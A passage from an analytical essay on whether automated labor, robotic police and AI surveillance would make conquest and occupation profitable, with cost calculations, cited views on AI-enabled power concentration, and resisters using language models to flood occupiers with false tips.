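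That small gain is easy to lose. If resisters destroy so many machines that each post costs $100,000 a year, the occupier loses $6 billion a year. If harsh policing makes people work less and the yearly gain falls by a tenth, the occupier loses $1 billion. If AI replaces the foreign troops but none of the other costs fall, the occupier loses $8 billion.

The robots that Aschenbrenner imagines could be much cheaper. If machines filled all 600,000 posts at $10,000 each, and the remaining costs came to $2 billion, control would cost $8 billion a year. The occupier would then gain $22 billion a year and recover the cost of even the expensive war in about nine years. So the dispute is largely about how cheaply machines can do the work of control and whether they can do nearly all of it, since doing half would often not be enough.

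### Conquest without local labor

A conqueror that wants only land or minerals may not need anyone to obey. Liberman's argument that conquest can be profitable depends on making the defeated work, and Brooks replies that a modern workforce is hard to exploit. Both points matter less if machines do the work. Aschenbrenner expects labor to become fully automated, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI agents effectively turn capital into labor. They do not apply this to conquest, but it implies that an invader could bring its own workforce, drive the inhabitants out and keep the mines. This would be brute force, because it would not depend on the inhabitants deciding to obey.

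Suppose a mining region produces minerals worth $20 billion a year and extracting them costs $8 billion. A conqueror that seizes the region saves $12 billion a year compared with buying the minerals. If 20,000 guards at $250,000 each per year can protect the mines and the road to the coast, control costs $5 billion a year and the yearly profit is $7 billion. A war that cost $70 billion would take ten years to repay, and one that cost $7 billion would take a year. Military superiority matters a great deal in this case because control was already cheap and the war was the main expense.

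The argument is sound within its limits, and automation makes it more dangerous. Expelling or killing a population has always required many people to carry out the orders. Some soldiers refuse, and others talk about what they have done, but a robotic army might do neither.

Several things would still limit such conquests. The people driven out might still be governed by the conqueror's enemy, as Hamas governed the people in the rest of Gaza while Israel controlled about half of it. Expelled people and their allies could attack the mines, roads and ships, as Iran attacked tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Other governments might cut off trade or arm the victims. Nuclear weapons would protect the countries that have them unless AI could defeat those weapons. These dangers to the conqueror are smallest when the target is weak and has few allies, so the argument applies best to thinly populated,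 mineral-rich places that no major power would defend.

It is also unclear whether land would be worth fighting for. If machines make labor very cheap, land and minerals could become the scarcest things in the economy and so more valuable. Drexler expects the opposite because he thinks AI could make both sides so rich that conquest would add little. In his illustration, cooperation is worth 95 to each side, while domination is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser, so a state should try to dominate only if it is at least 97.5 percent sure of winning. He admits that these numbers may leave out the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred soil. Governments have often fought for land that had little economic value.

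### AI on the resisting side

Resisters would probably have AI too. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and Barnett and Scher think companies will probably release such models openly where governments regulate AI lightly. A resistance movement could use them to forge documents, plan sabotage or find weaknesses in the occupier's software.

The resistance could also use AI to send the occupier false tips. Suppose the occupier receives 1,000 honest tips a month, and the resistance uses a language model to write 99,000 plausible false ones, so that only 1 percent of the tips are true. The occupier's own AI could discard many of the fakes by checking details against phone records and video, but it would have to be very accurate. Even if it rejected 99 percent of the false tips and none of the true ones, about half of those left would be false.

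The occupier would usually have better models and far more computing power than the resistance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep track of advanced chips so that hostile groups can't get them. An occupier could try the same, or cut off electricity and the internet, but its own services and surveillance need both. The resistance also has the easier task, because it only has to make the territory not worth controlling, while the occupier has to protect every power line and repair shop.

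If the leader's AI were years ahead, the resisters' tools might hardly matter. But Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any such lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal American algorithms and models, so by his own account a large and lasting lead is far from certain.

### Control at home before control abroad

Automated control would probably become cheap at home before it did abroad. A government already has its own citizens' tax records, photographs and phone data, and its officials speak their language. Most of the police are already in place, and many citizens accept their authority. A foreign occupier has to acquire all of this while under attack. This may help explain why, after police departments bought AI, police hiring rose in Xinjiang but fell elsewhere in China.

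Aschenbrenner describes a dictator using robotic police and lie detectors to watch his own population, but says much less about how that dictator would rule foreigners. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise mention an "unshakable totalitarian regime" that transforms government at home and gives it leverage abroad. Katzke and Futerman argue that in a democracy, an AI able to dominate other countries would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. Amadori and colleagues think it is unclear whether the winner of an AI race could keep its own country stable.

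Cheap control at home could also make occupations abroad last longer. Voters, taxpayers and tired soldiers have often forced governments to abandon occupations that cost more than they brought in. A ruler with an automated army and police force would need much less of their support, so he could continue an unprofitable occupation for as long as he was willing to pay for it.
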